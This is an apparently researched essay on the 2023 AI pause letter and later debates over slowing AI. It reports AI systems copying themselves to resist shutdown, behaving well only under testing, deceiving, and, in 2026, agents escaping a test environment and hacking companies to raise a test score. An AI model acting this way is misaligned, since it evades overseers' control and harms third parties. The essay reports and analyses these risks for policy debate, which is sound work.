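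The proposed pause covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which few companies could do, so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. People could keep using GPT-4, companies could keep selling it, and researchers could keep studying or improving smaller models. The signatories also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", so a promise by OpenAI alone would not have met their terms.

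The signatories' main reason was that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". They cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a Microsoft paper on early experiments with the model. This was the most direct political use of the benchmark results. The phrase was fair for exams and short questions but too strong for most jobs, since METR later found that GPT-4 failed half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person five minutes. The speed of improvement was a better argument, because it did not depend on GPT-4 being as good as a lawyer.

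The signatories then asked four questions, about machines flooding the public with propaganda, automating even fulfilling jobs, eventually replacing humans, and taking control of civilisation. They objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training and to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the signatories responded that "that point is now."

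During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were supposed to write shared safety rules and arrange independent audits. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard, and the footnote supporting it cites a weaker one, an international principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A car, for example, poses a reasonable risk, but nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it will never hurt anyone.

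The signatories called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to a pause. They did not say how long governments should wait, which governments they meant, or what legal power those governments could use.

They also wanted governments and developers to start on seven longer-term measures at the same time:

- new regulators that deal only with AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large collections of computing power
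- watermarks and similar methods for identifying AI-made content and leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to handle economic and political disruption.

These measures would have made sense with or without a pause, and most of them could not have been ready in six months. The signatories named four precedents for holding back a technology: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. Grace's list also included cloning and inheritable genetic changes.

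### How to measure "more powerful than GPT-4"

Nobody can know how powerful a model will be before training it, so the call for a pause needed a measure that could be applied beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested measuring the total computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold.

Basing the limit on training compute was practical, because a company plans its compute before training starts. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so a regulator would have had to demand it or rely on outside estimates. Elsewhere the FAQ describes the limit as applying to models "larger than GPT-4", but a model's size is different from its training compute, and a smaller model can perform better. DeepMind's Chinchilla had outperformed a model four times its size.

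A limit on compute also allows some progress. If algorithmic efficiency improves by two to three times a year, after six months a developer needs only about 60% to 70% of GPT-4's compute to match it. A training run that used slightly less compute than GPT-4 would therefore stay within the limit and produce a better model.

The request was also modest relative to recent growth rates. Training compute was growing four to five times a year, which means it doubled roughly every six months, so a perfectly observed pause would have postponed about one doubling. Compute had grown 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The institute conceded that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and hoped that the call for a pause would create the political will for it.

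### Signatures and first replies

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time the press reported the letter on 29 March. The count reached 27,565 by 5 May and more than 33,000 by September, according to Fortune (2023). The institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among them. Some early names were fake, because the letter spread on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. The institute later said it had confirmed everyone at the top of the list.

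The range of signatories was more impressive than their number. Besides Bengio and Russell, they included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for doubting that language models are intelligent. The list of prominent signatories has three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

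Musk's signature got the most attention and probably did the cause some harm. Two weeks before the date on the letter, he had registered an AI company, xAI, in Nevada.

As Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported, the letter divided AI's critics as well as its industry. Some researchers who study existing harms, such as bias, thought it promoted science fiction, although it cited their work. Other replies came from both directions:

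- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, called the letter far too weak in an essay for *Time*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at an event on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023), he added that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it.
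- Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubted that asking "one particular group" to stop would help and asked whether every country would agree.
- Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, accused the organisers that September of "virtue signaling" that cost them credibility with developers. His own company was then trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Altman's reply also shows that a pause by one company would have meant little. In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) noted. If OpenAI kept to that, it went almost eight months after the letter without starting its next big model, longer than the signatories had asked for. Meanwhile it was adding features to GPT-4 that Altman admitted raised safety issues, and Google was building Gemini.

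### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened with a recording about the dangers of unregulated technology. ChatGPT had written the text, and a program had read it in an imitation of his voice (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman agreed that the technology could go badly wrong and proposed a government agency that would license the most capable systems. The law firm Pillsbury noted that several senators supported the idea of a federal AI agency, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Altman still opposed a pause for a fixed number of months. He preferred safety standards that would stop a company only if its model failed to meet them.

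Altman's request for regulation was unusual for the head of a fast-growing company. It was also convenient, because a company with many lawyers can get a licence more easily than a new competitor can. The hearing did not establish how strict a licence he would have accepted.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio among the scientists who signed, and Altman and Demis Hassabis among the heads of laboratories.

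In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) compared the new letter with the pause letter. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed this time, but Musk, Wozniak and everyone at Meta did not. Hinton had kept quiet in March because he still worked for Google. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director and the lead author of the MMLU benchmark, said a longer text might have obscured the message and given people small details to object to.

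Meyer suspected that company leaders liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful and did not restrict them. Hassabis's choices fit this explanation. He signed the 2015 letter and the 2023 statement, neither of which asked DeepMind to stop anything, but he did not sign the pause letter that came between them. His concern could still be sincere, because a company head can believe that the whole industry should slow down and not want to commit his own laboratory to it.

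The statement made it much harder to dismiss the worry about extinction as coming only from outsiders who did not understand the technology, because the people building the most advanced systems had signed it.

### PauseAI

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI the same month to campaign for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The group wanted the halt to last until developers could show that their systems were safe, rather than end on a fixed date. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, and others followed in London and elsewhere. The demonstrations were small, but they drew people who were neither researchers nor executives.

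### Public opinion

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | Sample | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
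| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

The December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch and found that concern had hardly changed. Concern then rose 14 points over the next eight months, a period that included the rival chatbots, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. The surveys cannot show which of these mattered most. Concern was still about as high two years later, when many more people had used the technology.

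In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause and 19% to 23% opposed one, depending on the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found less support that month in a survey of 2,444 adults, with 51% in favour and 25% against. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes Tegmark as citing a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but Tegmark did not give its wording.

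Support clearly exceeded opposition in all of these surveys. However, people can agree with a pause in a survey without giving anything up, and a politician cannot tell from the answers how many would change their vote over it.

### What happened instead of a pause

Six months after the letter, AI development was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and in July 2025 Musk's xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4.

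Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to let people discuss slowing down without others calling them Luddites. Organisers have a reason to say this after a campaign fails, and nothing in the letter suggests that the request was symbolic. Still, within days of the letter's publication, the FAQ had mentioned building political will, so Tegmark did not simply invent a new goal in September.

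The campaign did well by that looser standard. The White House got companies to make voluntary safety commitments, regulators in Europe and China hurried to finish their rules, and Britain prepared to hold an international summit in November on the most advanced models. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought the American commitments were "not nearly up to the task" and put more hope in the summit.

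It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, and ChatGPT alone would have led to some hearings and new rules. The letter probably made the speed of AI development part of the discussion. Governments would have looked into privacy, bias and false information anyway, but they had less reason to ask whether companies should train the next model at all.

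More people have joined the call since then. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has over 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* by July 2026. Altman, who had thought the 2023 letter lacked technical detail, told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording and had discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House.

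## Would slowing down make AI safer?

The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 employees' petition are both based on the assumption that AI would be safer if it developed more slowly. Even if everyone agreed to slow down, a slowdown would make AI safer only if people used the extra time well and the delay did not cause more harm than it prevented.

### The argument from lagging safety work

The main argument for slowing down has three premises:

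1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control them.
2. Some mistakes with very capable systems would be permanent.
3. Extra time would let safety research and public institutions catch up.

On the first premise, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, while investment in training the leading models triples every year. Little work was being done on safety, but these figures don't measure how much is needed. Better evidence is that the available tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Researchers also understand too little of what happens inside a large model to settle the question by examining it.

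The second premise matters because most technologies became safer through accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix it. This stops working if an accident leaves people unable to fix anything, which is what Bengio and colleagues fear from AI systems that act on their own. Training rewards a rough measure of what developers want, so a system can learn a goal that differs from theirs. To keep people from stopping it, a capable enough system might then copy itself to other computers, acquire money and win people's trust. People could also lose control gradually, if companies and armies left more and more decisions to AI because human checks were slow and expensive.

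All of this was a forecast about future systems, and the paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about how such risks would arise. People who find the forecast convincing see little sense in waiting to learn from experience. For example, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban now rather than after another warning.

The third premise needs the most support, because a slowdown without safety work could leave the gap as wide as before. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to prepare rules that tighten automatically when models reach certain abilities. These rules would include the power to halt development, but Bengio and colleagues did not ask for a general pause. More spending on safety could narrow the gap even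 without a slowdown.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of slowing down. The paper models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all mental work. The model has two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up with every month that a risky system is in use, while step hazard comes with every increase in ability, however long the increase takes. In the model, slowing down adds state hazard without reducing step hazard, so it increases the total danger unless safety research reduces it in the meantime.

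In the model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that delays the end of the period by a year raises this by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. If research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a one-year pause devoted to safety research cuts the chance to about 15%. Both the 75% and the assumed productivity come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the sizes of these effects are much less meaningful than their directions.

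In the same model, the outcome depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. To keep the danger from the final system below about 5% a month, research has to reduce it 57-fold, or halve it nearly six times. This takes about 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. If research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, longer than the entire period Gan allows, which is 30 months including a year's delay.

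This uncertainty is not a reason to rule out slowing down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that some opponents accept that humanity might need more time to survive. If they still reject any restraint, they have no plan for surviving in that situation.

### What researchers and governments would do with the time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, but he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for safety was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In 2026, AI agents at several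 companies acted outside their assigned tasks, and he fears that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes very fast progress for a few weeks or months, while researchers test the real system and use it to help them. He then assumes about a year of fairly fast progress, followed by a long slowdown as the easy problems run out.

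Research on weak systems has carried over to stronger ones before. The human-feedback training behind ChatGPT, for example, began with simulated robots and Atari games. A better understanding of GPT-4's inner workings, or better ways to test it, might also have carried over to later models.

Governments also had a lot of work to do that did not require a stronger model. Bengio and colleagues wanted them to hire technical experts, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and give outside auditors full access to models. Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within agreed limits. Regulators would need time to learn how to judge these arguments.

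A six-month pause in 2023 could have delayed all later models by up to six months. This would not have helped research that requires a capable agent, because the agent would have arrived later too. But a parliament writing a law before such agents arrive would benefit about equally from six extra months whenever it got them. Amodei therefore seems right about much of the technical work but not about institutions. It is unclear whether governments would have used the time. Bengio and colleagues still judged that government plans fell far short when *Science* published their paper in May 2024, 14 months after the letter. Bostrom notes that pausing too early can also backfire, because people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

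Gan compared starting dates for a one-year safety pause and found that starting immediately was best, because early results protect people for longer. This held even if research became three times as productive as models improved. Waiting was better only if half of the early knowledge also became obsolete. In that case, the best start was about nine months later, which lowered the chance of catastrophe by only three more percentage points than starting immediately. Gan's scenario begins with much stronger AI than existed in 2023, so it cannot settle the argument about that year.

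Which activities a pause should forbid also depends on how people want to use the time. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do much of the safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. A pause would then have to leave researchers with capable models and enough chips to run them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the problem is too hard for people as they are, so they would use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to the human brain, and doubts a ban could last that long.

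### How an overhang could cancel the gain

Some progress, such as the development of better chips, would continue during a pause on training. Developers could use this accumulated progress, called an overhang, all at once when the pause ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists a hardware overhang among the things that could increase the risk from AI.

The rates that Bengio and colleagues give are enough for a rough estimate of its size. Each year, spending on training triples, chips do 1.4 times as much for the same money, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, therefore grows by 3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5 times a year. Suppose that it grows by a factor r in a normal year and by a smaller factor s in each year of a pause lasting P years. If developers use everything they have saved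 up as soon as the pause ends, the remaining delay is

P × (1 − ln s / ln r).

For a two-year pause, this gives the following results.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute | Normal progress saved up | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | none | 24 months |
| Chips | 2× | 3 months | 21 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 12× | 13 months | 11 months |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 110× | 24 months | none |

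In the last case, the first model after the pause is as powerful as if there had been no pause. This could happen even if nobody cheats, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their users and could switch them to training the day the pause ended. The third case is probably too pessimistic about algorithms, since researchers need large training runs to recognise the best ones. Gains in chips and algorithms would have less than doubled effective compute during a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023, so overhang was a weak objection to that proposal.

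A pause can still do some good even if developers later make up the lost time, because safety researchers have had two more years to work. The greater worry is that developers will catch up so fast that there is little time to learn from the models in between. In Gan's model, however, fast catch-up helps because developers spend less time at the most dangerous levels. An early one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Such a pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13 of the 18, because the system people keep using during it is already dangerous.

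That result assumes that a given increase in ability is equally dangerous at any speed. The monthly danger from increasing ability might instead rise with the square of the speed. In the third case in the table, developers who use 13 months of saved-up progress in the first year, on top of the usual 12, move about twice as fast as normal. They would face four times the monthly danger for half as long, so the total danger of those steps would double. The pause would then help only if safety research had more than halved the danger in two years. With all computing power on safety, halving it takes about three months at the productivity Gan assumes, but 29 months at a tenth of that productivity. At the lower productivity, the faster progress after the pause would add more danger than the research had removed.

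Developers could avoid most of this by not using the progress saved up during a pause to go faster. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. The company can then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. Carlsmith likewise prefers continued restraint at each new level of ability over a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. A long pause with a fixed end date and no rules for what comes next is the most vulnerable to overhang.

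### Whether future dangers distract from present harms

Some of the pause letter's sharpest critics thought it focused on the wrong dangers. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They criticised the letter for hype about imagined digital minds and for ignoring how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

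They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring current harms was a privilege some people did not have.

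The criticism is partly unfair, because the letter mentioned propaganda and called for auditing and legal liability. But a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would not have helped those artists and workers, since companies could have kept selling the systems they already had. A slower pace also doesn't change who decides what to build. Gebru and colleagues objected to treating ever larger models as inevitable and to leaving the public to choose only the speed.

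The claim that concern about future risks crowds out concern about present harms is harder to support. Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between them, arguing that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. The demands of people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones also overlap. An auditor with full access to a model can check it for racial bias as well as for an ability to break into computers, and a company liable for foreseeable harm is liable for both kinds. The two groups are more likely to compete for politicians' time and research money, and a campaign that talks only about extinction could seriously set back work on present harms by drawing both away.

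### AI as a normal technology

Other critics think the danger itself is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies. Businesses need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so Narayanan predicts in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that the effects will take decades.

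Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They also doubt that a badly behaved system would ever get much power. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would redesign it long before giving it an important job.

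This reasoning works for a system that misbehaves openly, but it is weaker for one that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage because they can look inside the system. Bengio and colleagues think researchers cannot yet do this well enough. Both sides want more research on this, and the results could change either side's mind.

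The essay also argues that restricting AI could make people less safe. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters are a better defence than a model that refuses. People who protect computer systems also need powerful AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

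The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology view of the economy but not of the risks, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not expect. In reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability from spreading for a few months at most, and that governments should focus on defences. But hospitals, schools and power grids need time to build those defences. The paper accepts that limiting access may help briefly, and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. So even on the normal-technology view there is a case for slower releases, though a much weaker one for slower training.

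By late 2026, the evidence supported parts of both views. AI had advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than most forecasters expected, which makes it hard to argue that its abilities are mainly hype. AI's effect on employment was still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. However, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, slow adoption by employers gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first.

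### The cost of delay

If AI leads to better medicine, some people will die because it was delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On this view, building it is like having risky surgery for heart disease that would otherwise be fatal.

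Bostrom starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If success would give them 1,400 years and failure would kill everyone at once, building it raises their life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below 97%. With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

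Almost nobody proposes never building advanced AI, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than a person's chance of dying during that year. The answer depends heavily on the death rate used. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which is 1 divided by the 40 years people have left on average. Carlsmith considers this too high and uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year.

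Suppose that launching today carries a 15% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research reduces the risk by a tenth every year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If 2.5% of people die that year, and each of them loses an 85% chance of a much longer life, the loss from waiting is about 2.1 points, so it would be better to launch immediately. At a death rate of 0.75%, the loss is only 0.6 points, and waiting makes sense for about eight years. The lower rate seems better for judging a short delay. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now.

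Even with the higher rate, Bostrom does not conclude that companies should always rush. When the initial risk is substantial, the best delay in these models is usually between a few months and a few years, often after the system exists but before its full release. A very long wait makes sense mainly if the risk starts high and falls slowly.

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, expected people to quote it as a general argument for speed, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. At 58, Häggström has more to gain from early medical advances than most people, but would rather not risk dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

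Including future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because they would lose everything to extinction and very little to a delay. But McAleese notes that superintelligence could also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the rest. Carlsmith puts the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at about 0.1% a year. To justify waiting, safety work would have to lower the risk from AI by only slightly more than that each year, which Carlsmith thinks is easily achievable for at least a few years.

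A slowdown would probably also do less harm to health than these models imply, because in them death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. New treatments need clinical trials, and then take years to reach most of the world. A limit on the most powerful general models would also let scientists keep using existing ones and narrow systems such as AlphaFold 2.

Users would notice a slowdown early. Under Gan's most cautious plan, a company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year and then serves no customers until development is finished. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of the value over the first two. Under a less cautious plan, they lose 4.1% over five years and about half over the first two. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8% under this plan and 2% under the most cautious one.

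Carlsmith thinks a pause should end when another year of it would reduce the danger from AI by less than it would increase other dangers. He therefore disagrees with campaigners who would continue a pause until someone can prove that AI is safe, or who would support one even if the risk from AI were 1% or less.

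## Could companies and governments slow down together?

Few people who want slower AI development expect one company to achieve it alone. A company that stopped would lose customers and investors while its rivals carried on, and powerful models would arrive almost as soon. A slowdown therefore needs an agreement that every party has a reason to keep. By late 2026 the heads of four leading American AI companies had endorsed slower development, but they had accepted delays of only weeks.

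### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, simplifies the problem to two companies that can each slow down or race. The table shows invented payoffs for company A under two views of the race. Company B's payoffs mirror A's.

| What the companies do | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
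| A races, B slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. An inspector who only reports what B is doing cannot fix this, because A does better by racing even when it is certain that B has slowed down. But a fine of more than one point would make slowing down the better choice, because racing gains A only one point. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than two points.

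When the same companies face this choice again and again, the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating in place of the fine. A company that cheats gains one point at first, then loses two in every later round. The threat fails if a company can win for good by racing for a single round.

In the trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, two companies both do best if both slow down, because a company that races alone risks a disaster that would hurt it too. But company A still races if it expects company B to race. Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. Slowing down is better whenever p is above 50%, so an agreement mainly needs to make each company confident enough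 that the other will slow down.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It points out that a country never needs to be certain that its rival will hold back, so verification does not have to be perfect. It may still have to be very good. If country A's payoff from being left behind is −4 instead of 0, the confidence it needs rises from 50% to 83%.

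Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous racing is and how much more the winner gets. Suppose that slowing down together is safe, that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing, and that leading alone is worth 20% more than sharing the lead. If the others slow down, a company then does better by racing as long as the risk of disaster is below 17%. If leading alone is worth twice as much as sharing the lead, that limit rises to 50%. A company can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

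Researchers disagree about which description is right. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that, if its assumptions about payoffs hold, everyone accelerating is the only stable outcome of a single round. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same dilemma but rejects it, arguing that racing adds danger and makes opponents more likely to race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that any solution to a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. An agreement with both inspections and penalties is therefore the safer design when nobody is sure which game they are playing.

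*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When neither company is ahead, both pause as long as their models are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. If the gap is larger, they race, presumably because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much. In this model, companies can cooperate without a government, but only if they start early enough.

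### Safety frameworks and voluntary delays

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of danger by what a model could do, such as seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if one reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

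The frameworks did lead to better safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's danger level for biological weapons. But companies weakened or dropped their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals continued, reasoning that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. Such promises became harder to keep as models approached the danger levels.

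Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that when a company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the company pauses and tells other developers, who pause work on similar models. The companies then investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety standards. The company that found the danger would no longer fall behind its competitors for reporting it. However, every company would have a new reason not to test its models too thoroughly, since a failed test would trigger a pause.

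Companies held back a few times in 2026. OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach in July. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

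Shelving a finished model is expensive, so this is good evidence that internal standards can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a company will slow its research, because a company can keep developing new models after shelving one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why people considered coordination so hard. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all said that AI was a huge danger to humanity, and Grace wondered what was stopping four people from reaching an agreement.

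On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. Under the company's conditions, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is what a company in a trust dilemma would prefer.

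A company gives up nothing by calling for a joint slowdown while there is no way to verify one. Scientific American reported that Anthropic offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few other specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that the proposal was not a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

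Events that summer made the idea more popular. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* followed a week later. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

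The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing, meaning limits on how fast capabilities grow. Many people assumed it asked for more, but as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out, the petition did not ask anyone to change speed yet. The signatories explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

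In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should slow down now. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
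2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
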